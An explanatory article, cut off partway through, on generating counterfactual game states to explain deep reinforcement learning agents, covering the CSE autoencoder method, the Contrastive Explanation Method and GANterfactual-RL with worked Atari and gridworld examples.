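# Generating counterfactual game states to explain deep reinforcement learning agents

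## What is a counterfactual game state?

A counterfactual game state is a version of a situation that a game-playing agent faced, changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. Researchers generate such states to explain deep reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error and choose actions using a neural network too large for anyone to read. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the Atari game Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen trades fire with approaching enemies. The agent moves left and shoots on the original screen, but moves right when one enemy is removed. Comparing the two screens gives a viewer reason to think that this enemy influenced the agent's choice.

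Olson, Neal and colleagues introduced the idea to reinforcement learning in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), and the literature has stayed small. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that counterfactual methods remain under-represented among them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic write that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as gridworlds (small board-like worlds made of cells) and Atari games. They try to go further by testing on a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations.

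### The agent and its input

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step it receives a state, which is a description of the current situation, and picks one of a fixed set of actions. The environment (here, the game) then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and pays out a reward, which is a number. Researchers formalise this as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns to maximise the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

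$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Some networks, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), estimate the return the agent can expect from taking each action now and following its policy afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Others, such as those trained with the A3C algorithm, output a probability for each action. Below, $\pi(s) = a$ means that $a$ has the highest estimate or probability in state $s$.

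For an Atari agent, the state is a picture. Olson and colleagues shrink and crop each frame to 80 by 80 monochrome pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. A single frame cannot show which way a bullet is flying, so the network receives the current frame and the three before it, a practice known as frame stacking. The input is therefore 4 × 80 × 80 = 25,600 numbers. Four convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, and one further layer reduce these to 256 numbers, which a last layer converts into action probabilities.

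Olson and colleagues use "state" to mean a single game frame, the picture a person sees, but the policy's input is a stack of four frames. If someone erased an enemy from only the newest frame, the network would receive a sequence in which the enemy suddenly vanishes, which may never happen in the game.

### The definition

Call the situation under explanation the query state $s$, and let $a = \pi(s)$ be the action that the agent chose there. Someone names a different action $a'$, the target action. The counterfactual state is then

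$$s' = \arg\min_{x \in X} \; d(s, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(x) = a'$$

that is, the candidate $x$ closest to $s$ in which the policy chooses $a'$. Olson and colleagues put the same thing in words: a state that involves a minimal change to $s$ such that the policy chooses $a'$ instead of $a$.

The formula does not specify the distance $d$ or the set $X$ of candidates, and most of the differences between methods are in these two choices. The distance might be the number of changed pixels, the total change in brightness, the difference between the network's internal representations of the two pictures, or the number of moves that separate two positions. The set $X$ might contain every possible array of 25,600 numbers, only pictures that look like frames of the game, or only positions that the game can reach from $s$. Some methods also don't require a target action. In the bike-sharing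 network, an action consists of a station to take bikes from, a station to bring them to and a number of bikes up to ten. Because there are so many possible actions, Gajcin and colleagues accept any state in which the agent chooses a different action.

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind. Most of the philosophers and cognitive scientists reviewed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) hold that every why-question contrasts a fact with a "foil", something that did not happen, even when the questioner doesn't state it. With an agent, the foil is the target action $a'$, and the question is "why not $a'$?"

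That question can mean "what would have gone wrong?", which researchers can answer by playing out both actions and comparing the results. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes several methods that do this. The question can also mean "what would have to be different for the agent to do $a'$?", and a counterfactual state answers this second version. Writers in the field do not always distinguish the two. For example, Gajcin and colleagues introduce counterfactual explanations with a walking robot that turned left because it would have fallen into a hole had it gone straight on. That explanation is about consequences, but all four methods in their software library produce altered states.

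Olson and colleagues intended counterfactual states to be used for acceptance testing. A person watches a replay of the agent, stops at a key frame and asks for counterfactual states to check whether the agent has picked up on the relevant parts of the screen. They state that their method does not explain the long-term effects of following a policy.

### A dragon behind a wall

The gridworld in *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) illustrates the definition. An agent on a five-by-five board has to shoot a dragon. SHOOT succeeds only if the agent is in the same row or column as the dragon with nothing between them. Trees and walls in the middle column can block the shot. An agent directly beside an obstacle can remove it with CHOP, though walls are harder to chop than trees. Each action carries a penalty of 1 point, and hitting the dragon earns 10. With some probability, trees regrow and walls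 go up again.

Suppose the agent is in column 2, a wall is in column 3 and the dragon is in column 4, all in row 3, counting rows from the top. The agent could chop the wall and shoot. It could also walk round the wall by moving UP, RIGHT, RIGHT, which loses 3 points and gives it a clear shot from the cell above the dragon. If chopping a wall loses more than 3 points, a well-trained agent walks round, so it chooses UP in this query state. (DOWN would be equally good.) Someone watching asks, "Why not SHOOT?"

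| | Agent | Wall | Dragon | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query state | column 2, row 3 | column 3, row 3 | column 4, row 3 | UP |
| Wall removed | column 2, row 3 | none | column 4, row 3 | SHOOT |
| Agent moved | column 4, row 2 | column 3, row 3 | column 4, row 3 | SHOOT |

Either altered board is an answer to the question. Removing the wall gives the agent a clear row to the dragon, and moving the agent gives it a clear column with the wall still standing. The nearest cell with a clear line to the dragon is three moves away, so a single step would not have been enough.

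The distance $d$ determines which of the two boards is the counterfactual state. If $d$ counts changed cells, it is the board without the wall, because removing the wall changes one cell, while moving the agent changes two, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters. If $d$ is the number of points the agent would have to use to get there, it is the board with the agent moved, because three moves use fewer points than removing the wall. A person who saw only the board without the wall might conclude that this agent never shoots while a wall is standing, which the other board shows to be false.

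The set $X$ also matters. Gajcin and Dusparic count a board as realistic if it contains an agent and a dragon and has trees and walls only in the middle column. Without a rule like this, one could add a second dragon directly above the agent, which would also change just one cell and might well make the network choose SHOOT.

The same board shows what a counterfactual state adds to a saliency map, an older and more common kind of explanation that highlights the parts of a picture on which a decision depended. Gajcin and Dusparic, in their 2022 survey, describe two ways of making one. A researcher can blur or remove a part of the picture and measure how much the network's output changes, or can compute the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel. Greydanus and colleagues used blurring on Atari agents and found, for example, that an agent tunnelling through the bricks in Breakout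 attends to the top of the brick wall, where its later rewards lie. On the dragon board a saliency map would probably mark the cell with the wall. From that mark nobody could tell whether the wall would have to disappear, turn into a tree or stand one row lower, or what the agent would then do. (Olson and colleagues also cite evidence that saliency maps can lead people to wrong conclusions about an agent.)

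### Why changing the pixels directly fails

On a board of 25 cells a computer can try every small change. On 25,600 pixels it cannot, and the obvious alternative is to borrow the method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed for automated decisions about people. Their standard example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. To find such statements they solve

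$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, $x$ is the original input and $y'$ is the output that the person wants. The squared term penalises any gap between the model's output and $y'$, the second term penalises distance from the original input, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. In practice one solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. As in neural network training, the computation uses gradient descent, but it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. For $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest the sum of absolute changes (the L1 distance), with each feature's change divided by that feature's typical spread, because minimising this sum tends to leave most features unchanged. For an Atari agent, $x$ would be the stack of frames, $f_w$ the probability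 of the target action and $y'$ a value near 1.

The method can return nonsense even for a table with three columns. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, with race coded as 0 or 1. With a plain squared distance, the optimiser returned races of 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student. Rescaling the features brought the grades back into a sensible range. People can make such repairs by hand for three columns, but nobody can write pixel-by-pixel rules for which images are possible Space Invaders screens.

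Pixels also bring a problem that the table did not have, because many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the network's output. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to pixel $i$, then changing each pixel by a small amount $\delta_i$ changes the output by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. Shifting all 25,600 inputs by 0.001, each in the direction that pushes the output the same way, moves it by about 25.6 times the average size of $g_i$. Nobody could see such a shift, which is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

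A player would recognise a change such as the removal of an enemy. Suppose the enemy covers 25 pixels in each of the four frames and differs from the background by 0.5 in brightness. Erasing it changes 100 numbers by 0.5 each, an L1 distance of 50, compared with 25.6 for the invisible noise. The squared distances are 25 and 0.0256, a ratio of almost a thousand to one. If both changes flip the action, the noise is the better solution under either distance.

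An adversarial example is an input altered in this way, so slightly that people don't notice, even though the network's output changes. Wachter and colleagues called the smallest such change "a counterfactual by a different name". They suspected that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and warned that a solution should come from a "possible world" at least as much as it should be close to the original. They wanted more research on this before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images.

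Game-playing policies have the weakness too. In one example from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), a perturbation made the agent miss the ball and lose the point, even though the perturbed and original pictures were identical when stored as 8-bit images. Policies trained with A3C, the algorithm behind Olson and colleagues' agents, seemed more resistant than some others, though still vulnerable. Limiting the number of changed pixels does not solve the problem either. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), Qu, Sun and colleagues degraded the play of every Breakout policy they tested by changing 0.01% of the input, or two to three numbers in an input of 25,600. Training the policy against such attacks seems to move the weakness elsewhere. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that for Atari policies trained this way, the smallest effective perturbations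 lie more in the low frequencies, meaning broad, smooth changes across the picture. Such training would also replace the agent that someone wanted to explain with a different one.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what the change means to a person. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds give the same solutions, and bound how far apart the solutions can be otherwise. So if $X$ in the definition contains every array of pixels, an adversarial example is a valid counterfactual state. An engineer can learn from it that noise can change this agent's choice, but not whether the agent responds to enemies and bullets.

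### The Contrastive Explanation Method on Atari

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already tried to steer pixel changes towards meaningful ones. Their Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), proposed in *Explanations based on the Missing*, looks among other things for "pertinent negatives", which are features whose absence is necessary for the model's decision. The term comes from medicine. A patient with cough, cold and fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu, and the absence of sputum and chills rules out pneumonia. In an image of a handwritten 3, CEM's pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the 3 into a 5 if it were added. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual.

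CEM finds the addition $\delta$ to an image $x_0$ by solving

$$\min_{\delta} \; c\, f(x_0, \delta) + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert x_0 + \delta - AE(x_0 + \delta) \rVert_2^2$$

The function $f$ falls as the score of the original class drops relative to the highest-scoring other class, and stops falling once that other class leads by a set margin. The next two terms keep $\delta$ small and sparse. The last term, which is new, uses an autoencoder $AE$, a network trained to compress typical images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large rebuilding error means that $x_0 + \delta$ no longer resembles real data. Dhurandhar and colleagues say they adapted adversarial attack methods to explanation. They tested their work on handwritten digits, procurement records and brain scans, and used the autoencoder only for the digits.

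Olson and colleagues applied CEM to Atari frames, using pixels as the features and treating the pertinent negatives as counterfactual states. After an extensive search over the method's settings, they still got images that were either identical to the query state or full of scattered bright specks, which they call "snow". They judged the images too poor to use as a baseline in their study with human participants.

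Their explanation, that CEM is hard to tune for inputs with so many dimensions, is plausible. If the penalties on $\delta$ weigh too much, the image doesn't change, and if $c$ weighs too much, the optimiser can scatter bright pixels wherever the gradient points. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from the developers of a competing method, who show example images and give no counts. CEM also has a limitation that tuning wouldn't fix. Pertinent negatives only add to an image, so on a black background they can add an enemy but not remove one, and removing an enemy is what changes the action in the Space Invaders example.

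Editing larger regions of the image does not solve the problem. Computer vision researchers have made counterfactual images by swapping regions between two photographs or filling in a region with generated content. In 2019 Olson and colleagues argued that both methods produce unrealistic results on Atari, because Atari frames follow the rules of the game and a pasted patch easily breaks them.

### Two ways out

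The remaining option is to restrict $X$ from the start, which researchers have done in two ways. One is to train a generator, a network that learns from many recorded frames to draw similar ones. The method then changes the compact code from which the generator draws, rather than the pixels, to produce a whole new frame. Olson and colleagues built their generator around an autoencoder, and Huber and colleagues later used a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to tell generated frames from real ones. The results look like game screens because that is all the generator has learned to draw, but they need not follow the game's rules. For example, a counterfactual state for the submarine game Seaquest that Olson and colleagues published in 2019 shows two submarines.

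A method can also search for a counterfactual state among those the game has produced or can produce, instead of generating one. RACCER, the method that Gajcin and Dusparic tested on the dragon board, tries sequences of actions from the query state and checks what the policy would do in the states they lead to. For comparison with their generator, Olson and colleagues looked up the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had taken the target action. States found by searching are always real, but there may be none near the query state. Even with 25 million recorded steps to choose from, the closest match was sometimes far from it.

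## How does an autoencoder generate a counterfactual state?

Olson and colleagues' method, Counterfactual State Explanations (CSE), trains a generator network to redraw recorded frames from two inputs. The first is a short code that describes the state but leaves out, as far as possible, whatever would reveal the agent's choice of action. The second is the probability the agent gives each action. To explain a decision, CSE keeps the code for the query state, replaces the probabilities with ones that favour the target action, and runs the generator again to produce the counterfactual frame. If training has worked, only the parts of the frame related to the action change.

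### Splitting the agent

CSE does not alter the agent. Olson and colleagues treat its network as two parts, split just before the last layer. The first part, $A$, covers everything up to the 256 numbers, so $z = A(s)$. The second part, for which they keep the symbol $\pi$, is the last layer, a linear layer followed by a softmax (a function that converts any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1). The whole agent is then $\pi(A(s))$. Below, $\pi(z)$ is the full list of probabilities and $\pi(z, a)$ is the probability of action $a$.

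The last layer receives only $z$, so the agent gives two frames with the same $z$ the same probabilities, however different they look to a person. Distances between $z$ vectors therefore measure how far apart two situations are for this agent, and CSE uses such a distance as the $d$ in the definition of a counterfactual state. Searching 256 numbers with one layer above them is also much easier than searching 25,600 pixels with a whole network above them.

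It is hard to turn a new $z$ back into a picture. In their 2019 paper, Olson and colleagues built the simplest attempt for comparison. They trained a generator to redraw each frame from its $z$ alone, moved $z$ towards the target action by gradient descent, and had the generator draw the result. The frames were not fully realistic, and participants in their study rated them far below those of the full method. One likely cause is that $z$ only has to contain what the agent needs to choose an action, so it may lack much of what is on the screen. The new $z$ may also be one that no real frame would produce.

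Training a plain autoencoder only reduces the difference between the input, which the encoder compresses into a short code, and the copy that the decoder rebuilds from that code. According to *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues, 2017), this leaves the training examples in separate zones scattered chaotically across the latent space, the space of all possible codes, with "holes" in between where the decoder has had no training. A search of the latent space for a different action is likely to end up in a hole, where the decoder's output can look like nothing in the game.

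CSE deals with this by keeping the code that describes the picture fixed. It changes only the action probabilities and uses a separate autoencoder to keep them plausible.

### Keeping the action out of the code

Three networks learn to redraw the frames, and one more pair handles the probabilities. The sizes are those of the 2019 paper.

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder $E$ | a frame $s$ | a code $E(s)$ of 16 numbers |
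| Generator $G$ | $E(s)$ and the action probabilities | a frame |
| Discriminator $D$ | $E(s)$ | a guess at the action probabilities |
| Wasserstein autoencoder $E_W$, $D_W$ | the agent's $z$ (256 numbers) | a code of 128 numbers, and $z$ rebuilt from it |

The encoder and the generator together form an autoencoder, except that the generator gets the agent's probabilities as an extra input. Olson and colleagues feed them in at every layer of the generator and not only at the first. Over $N$ recorded frames, the reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between each frame and its redrawn version:

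$$L_{AE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \lVert G(E(s), \pi(A(s))) - s \rVert_2^2$$

With this loss alone, the generator would learn to ignore the probabilities. The encoder sees the whole frame, so $E(s)$ can contain everything the generator needs, including whatever made the agent choose its action. The probabilities then add no information, and changing them does not change the generated frame. Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) had the same problem in *Fader Networks*. They wanted to change one attribute in a photograph of a face, such as whether the person wears glasses, by giving the decoder a different value for that attribute, and found that the decoder ignored the value without a further constraint.

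CSE borrows their solution, which is to remove the information from the code. The discriminator learns to work out the agent's probabilities from $E(s)$ alone, with the loss

$$L_D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(A(s)) \rVert_2^2$$

while the encoder learns to make this impossible, with the loss

$$L_{Adv} = \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{s} -H(D(E(s))), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

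$H$ is the entropy of the discriminator's prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across the actions. With the six actions of Space Invaders, entropy is highest, about 1.79 (using natural logarithms), when each action has a probability of one sixth. It is about 0.28 when one action has a probability of 0.95 and the others have 0.01 each. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls as the prediction becomes more even. The networks train at the same time, so whenever the discriminator finds some trace of the action in $E(s)$, training pushes the encoder to remove it. Lample and colleagues use a different penalty, which rewards the encoder when the discriminator predicts the opposite attribute value. That works for a binary attribute, such as glasses or no glasses, but a list of six probabilities has no single opposite.

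The encoder is therefore trained to keep enough information for the generator to redraw the frame, but to leave out anything that would reveal the action. Olson and colleagues call the resulting code, $E(s)$, an action-invariant representation. Suppose an agent moves right when a bullet is falling towards its ship and otherwise stays where it is. A code that recorded the bullet would reveal the action, so training pushes the bullet out of $E(s)$. The generator is still penalised for failing to draw the bullet, and its only remaining clue is the list of action probabilities, so it learns to draw a bullet when "right" is likely. Given the same code and a list that favours staying, it should then draw the same scene without a bullet.

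With real agents, many things on the screen are correlated with an action without causing it, and the discriminator can use either correlations or causes to predict the action. If the ship is usually on the left when the agent moves right, the ship's position helps the discriminator. Training then pushes the encoder to remove the position from the code too, and the generator may move the ship along with the bullet.

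### The Wasserstein autoencoder

The last step is to choose the new list of probabilities. Olson and colleagues warn against simply setting the probability of the target action $a'$ to 1 and the others to 0, because the resulting list may not resemble any that the agent produces. An A3C agent usually spreads its probability over several actions, and the generator has learned to draw only from lists that this agent gave on real frames. If the new list is far from those, the generator's output is unpredictable for the same reason as a decoder's output in a hole.

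The method instead looks for a $z$ near the query state's own $z$ and lets the agent's last layer turn it into probabilities. To keep this search in sensible territory it uses a Wasserstein autoencoder, the type that Tolstikhin and colleagues proposed. In CSE this network never sees a picture. It compresses the agent's 256 numbers to 128 and rebuilds them, with the loss

$$L_{WAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \lVert D_W(E_W(z)) - z \rVert_2^2 + \text{MMD}, \qquad z = A(s)$$

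The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The other, the maximum mean discrepancy, is there to close the holes. Tolstikhin and colleagues pick a simple target distribution for the codes, usually a bell-shaped cloud around zero. At each training step they draw some points $z_i$ from the target and take the codes $\tilde z_i$ of some training examples. With a function $k$ that is large for points close together and small for points far apart, they compute

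$$\text{MMD} \approx \overline{k(z_i, z_j)} + \overline{k(\tilde z_i, \tilde z_j)} - 2\,\overline{k(z_i, \tilde z_j)}$$

where the bars are averages over pairs. If the codes fill the target cloud evenly, points from the two sets are on average as close to each other as points from the same set, and the sum is near zero. If the codes clump together and leave gaps, the middle average rises, the last one falls and the penalty grows.

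An older type, the variational autoencoder, also pushes its codes towards a target distribution, but it does so for each example separately. This makes the codes of different examples overlap, so the examples are harder to rebuild. The Wasserstein version only requires the codes as a group to match the target, so the codes of different examples can stay apart. Tolstikhin and colleagues tested both types on handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities, and the Wasserstein version produced better samples.

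Olson and colleagues say that such an autoencoder also preserves which points are close to each other, and they rely on this when they measure closeness in the 128-number space. The claim is plausible, but neither term of the loss compares the distance between two points before and after compression, so one would have to measure how well the smaller space preserves the agent's own distances.

### From the query state to the new frame

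The search starts from the compressed version of the query state, $E_W(A(s))$. Ideally it would find the nearest point $z_w$ for which the agent's most probable action is $a'$. Since gradient descent cannot easily handle a condition of that kind, Olson and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \; \lVert z_w - E_W(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_W(z_w), a')\bigr)$$

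The squared distance keeps $z_w$ close to where it started. The logarithm falls as the target action becomes more probable, and falls faster as the probability approaches 1. It is about −0.11 at a probability of 0.1, −0.92 at 0.6 and −2.3 at 0.9. Going from 0.1 to 0.6 therefore lowers the total only if it adds less than 0.81 to the squared distance. If it adds more, a point closer to the start gives a lower total. Another action may still be more likely at that point, which the original condition did not allow.

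The remaining steps take a fraction of a second:

1. The decoder $D_W$ turns $z_w^*$ back into 256 numbers.
2. The agent's last layer turns these into a new list of probabilities, $\pi(D_W(z_w^*))$.
3. The generator receives this list together with the old code $E(s)$ and draws the counterfactual frame, $s' = G(E(s), \pi(D_W(z_w^*)))$.

Because two game frames may differ only slightly, Olson and colleagues also show people a highlight mask, an image that marks the changes.

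The generator receives the list of action probabilities computed from $z_w^*$, not $z_w^*$ itself, so the search in the 128-number space affects the picture only through those probabilities. Space Invaders has six of them, and only five can vary freely because they add up to 1. For a given query state, CSE can therefore produce only the pictures that the generator draws as those five numbers vary. This set is far smaller than the set of all possible frames, which makes scattered noise of the kind that CEM produced unlikely. It also means that the method can't show the real reason for an action if varying those numbers can't express it. The search doesn't compare pictures, so $s'$ resembles $s$ only because the generator draws both from the same $E(s)$.

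### The weight $\lambda$

The weight $\lambda$ in the encoder's loss controls how strongly training removes information about the action from the code. In the 2021 paper, Olson and colleagues set it to 50 for most agents. If $\lambda$ is too low, the code keeps the information about the action, the generator makes little use of the probabilities, and the counterfactual frame is almost identical to the query state. If it is too high, the encoder removes so much information that the generator produces a distorted frame. Lample and colleagues report the same trade-off for faces, where a large weight gives blurry pictures and a small one gives weak changes. They start with a weight of zero and raise it slowly over the first 500,000 training steps, a schedule they found critical.

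The squared error causes the blur. Suppose a bullet could be in any of ten places, and the encoder has removed all information about which. If the generator draws a full-brightness bullet in a place picked at random, its expected squared error is 1.8. If it draws no bullet, the error is 1. The error is lowest, at 0.9, if it draws a faint grey smudge of brightness 0.1 in all ten places. A generator that lacks information about an object will therefore blur it or leave it out.

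No formula gives the right value of $\lambda$. The 2019 paper used 20, and in 2021 Olson and colleagues needed 100 for the agent they deliberately impaired for their user study. So how much changes between the query state and the counterfactual state depends partly on the researchers' choice of $\lambda$, not only on the agent. Someone who sees three enemies move in one frame and one enemy in another can't conclude that the agent paid attention to more enemies in the first case.

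### Why bullets disappeared

In the 2019 frames, small objects such as the shot in Space Invaders often vanished. Olson and colleagues considered most of the flaws in their frames minor, but they listed this one among the more noticeable and pointed out that it could matter more in games such as Pong, where the ball is tiny. It can also make the explanation misleading. If a shot appears in the query state but not in the counterfactual frame $s'$, a viewer will think that the shot influenced the agent, when the generator may only have failed to draw it. Comparing $s'$ with the generator's copy of the query state, $G(E(s), \pi(A(s)))$, would separate the two cases, because a shot that the generator can't draw would be missing from both.

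The generator can leave out small objects partly because they add little to the squared error. Suppose a shot covers two pixels of an 80 by 80 frame and differs from the background by 0.5 in brightness. Leaving it out adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the squared error. An error of 0.01 in each of the 6,400 pixels, about two and a half steps of an 8-bit image, adds 0.64. The generator can therefore reduce the error more by correcting a background that already looks right than by drawing the shot.

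For the 2021 paper Olson and colleagues adopted a remedy from Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, who trained networks to predict the next frame of a game so that an agent could practise inside the prediction. Kaiser and colleagues replaced the loss with

$$\max(\text{Loss}, C)$$

for a small constant $C$. Once a pixel's error is below $C$, improving it further no longer lowers the loss, so the pixel stops influencing the training. They found this clipping crucial for their models. Their explanation, which they offer as a conjecture, is that it keeps large areas of background from dominating and lets training concentrate on small but important things like the ball in Pong. CSE uses $C = 0.0001$. Applied to each pixel's squared error, that is a brightness error of 0.01, so in the example above the background would stop counting and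 the missing shot would still cost 0.5.

Clipping helps only if the generator has the information it needs to place the shot. If the encoder has removed that information, the smudge from the previous example is still the best solution.

### Training data

To collect frames, Olson and colleagues had each agent play for 25 million steps (40 million in 2019). On each step, the agent made a random move instead of its own choice with probability 0.2. A well-trained agent tends to repeat the same situations, and the random moves take it to others. Each frame still goes into the training set with the agent's own move probabilities, even if the move that followed was random.

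In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), including Olson, criticise data gathered in this way. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, which can bias training. The same states also recur across games, so they are counted many times. Agents use some actions far more often than others, so the training data contains few examples of the rare ones. This last problem seems the most serious for explanations, because a person who asks "why not $a'$?" may well mean an action the agent seldom takes.

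### What the frames show when the method works

Olson and colleagues published examples from four games. In Q\*bert, the player's character hops around a pyramid, trying to colour every square while avoiding enemies. In one query state, the agent was about to make a move other than "up and left". The counterfactual frame for "up and left" showed the square to the upper right in yellow, the colour of squares the character has already visited. This suggests that the agent keeps track of which squares it still has to colour and doesn't hop onto finished ones without a reason. In another pair, the counterfactual frame shows the character higher on the pyramid, where the agent would jump down and left.

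In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers. When the target action was to turn the submarine round while firing, the generator added an enemy on the left. Olson and colleagues conclude that the agent understands how enemies appear and which way the submarine is facing. A more cautious conclusion is that enemies on the left and turning to fire occur together in this agent's play. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a building, the generator removed an enemy overhead when the target action was "climb up".

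A person can describe these changes in words, which was the aim, and pixel-level methods had not produced changes like them. The examples were chosen for display, and the same set included the Seaquest frame with two submarines. For their user study, Olson and colleagues selected examples by a fixed rule. They picked query states with a heuristic based on the entropy of the action probabilities. The target for each state was the action, other than "do nothing", that required the largest move in the Wasserstein space. The rule prevented the researchers from picking flattering frames, but it also meant that participants saw the most distant alternative to each decision. The closest one would have better fit the idea of a minimal change.

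### Which parts are necessary?

The comparison generator in the 2019 paper lacked the encoder, the discriminator and the Wasserstein autoencoder, so we can't tell which omission made its frames poor. In 2021 Olson and colleagues added an appendix with ten ablations, versions of the method with parts removed or changed. One version without the Wasserstein autoencoder still produced frames of the same quality, and another version did as well as the full method.

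This weakens the case for the Wasserstein autoencoder, at least for how the frames look. Holes in the agent's latent space would spoil the frame if the generator built it from a point in that space, as the 2019 comparison generator did. In the full method, the generator builds the frame from $E(s)$, which stays fixed, and the agent's action probabilities, so a badly placed $z$ can do harm only by producing unusual probabilities. The autoencoder may still help the search find probabilities that are typical of the agent. Someone rebuilding the method could reasonably start without it and see whether anything gets worse.

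### No loss checks the finished frame

CSE has no step that ensures the agent chooses $a'$ when it receives the finished frame. During training, the generator only redraws recorded frames from their own codes and probabilities. It first combines the code of one situation with the probabilities of another when someone asks for a counterfactual state. The search ensures that $a'$ is likely according to the new probabilities, but these are an input to the generator, and no loss depends on whether the agent would produce similar probabilities when shown the finished frame. Olson and colleagues acknowledged this, according to Huber and colleagues.

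Huber and colleagues fed CSE's generated frames back into several agents and found that they led to the target action in only 17% to 28% of cases. They suggest two reasons. The losses involve the action only in the latent spaces, never in the final pixels, and training focuses on making the code independent of the action, which is a different goal from making the frame lead to a particular action. They were comparing CSE with their own method, but their explanation follows from the losses and doesn't depend on their numbers.

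The same gap appears in work on faces. When Lample and colleagues asked people to identify the attribute in altered photographs, the answers matched the intended change in 97% of cases for smiles, 77% for glasses and 66% for open or closed mouths. Lample and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to recognise the attributes. After each round of training the model, they checked whether the classifier recognised the swapped attribute in the generated pictures, which helped them decide which version of the model to keep. Nobody would need to train such a classifier for a game-playing agent, since the agent itself determines which action a frame leads to.

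In 2019 Olson and colleagues declined to measure a finished frame's quality by the probability the agent gives $a'$ on it, because adversarial examples and obviously unrealistic pictures can score well. A loss that rewarded this probability directly might teach the generator to hide small adversarial patterns in its frames. The agent's response should therefore not be the only test. But a frame on which the agent does not choose $a'$ fails the definition of a counterfactual state, however realistic it looks, and a viewer who takes it for one will learn something false about the agent.

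CSE also requires training new networks for each agent, on millions of that agent's own steps. The search uses the agent's internal vector $z$ and the gradients of its last layer, so it can't explain an agent if only its actions are visible. The losses assume action probabilities, so a DQN's estimated returns would first have to be converted into values that can be treated as probabilities. Each explanation also requires its own gradient descent. Huber and colleagues found that this took 0.02 seconds on average for some agents and 6.2 seconds for the normally trained Space Invaders agent, compared with about 0.01 seconds for a generator that needs only a single pass.

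## How does a GAN generate a counterfactual state?

CSE often fails to change the agent's action because none of its losses depends on which action the agent would take in the finished frame. Huber and colleagues designed GANterfactual-RL to fix this. Its generator takes a recorded frame and a target action and generates the counterfactual frame in one step. During training, a second network scores each generated frame on how much it looks like the game and how likely the agent would be to take the target action in it.

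Two networks that train like this form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator produces data, and the discriminator estimates whether an example came from the generator or from the real training set. Whenever the discriminator detects a flaw that only generated frames have, the generator can lower its loss by removing the flaw, and the discriminator then has to find another. After training, only the generator is used, as Saulières notes.

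CSE also has a discriminator, but its input is the code $E(s)$, not an image. A discriminator that takes images as input changes which errors remain after training. An autoencoder that has lost information about a bullet can lower its squared error by drawing a faint grey smudge. Real frames contain no such smudges, so a GAN's discriminator learns to detect them, and the generator does better by drawing a sharp bullet or none at all.

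### Actions as domains

GANs can also edit pictures. In image-to-image translation, a generator turns a picture from one group, called a domain, into a picture from another and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. The standard example is turning horses into zebras. Training needs a collection of pictures from each domain, but not pairs that show the same animal with and without stripes. This suits game-playing agents, because nobody has pairs of frames that differ only in the feature that made the agent turn left.

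Huber and colleagues define the domains by what the agent does:

$$A_i = \{\, s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \,\}$$

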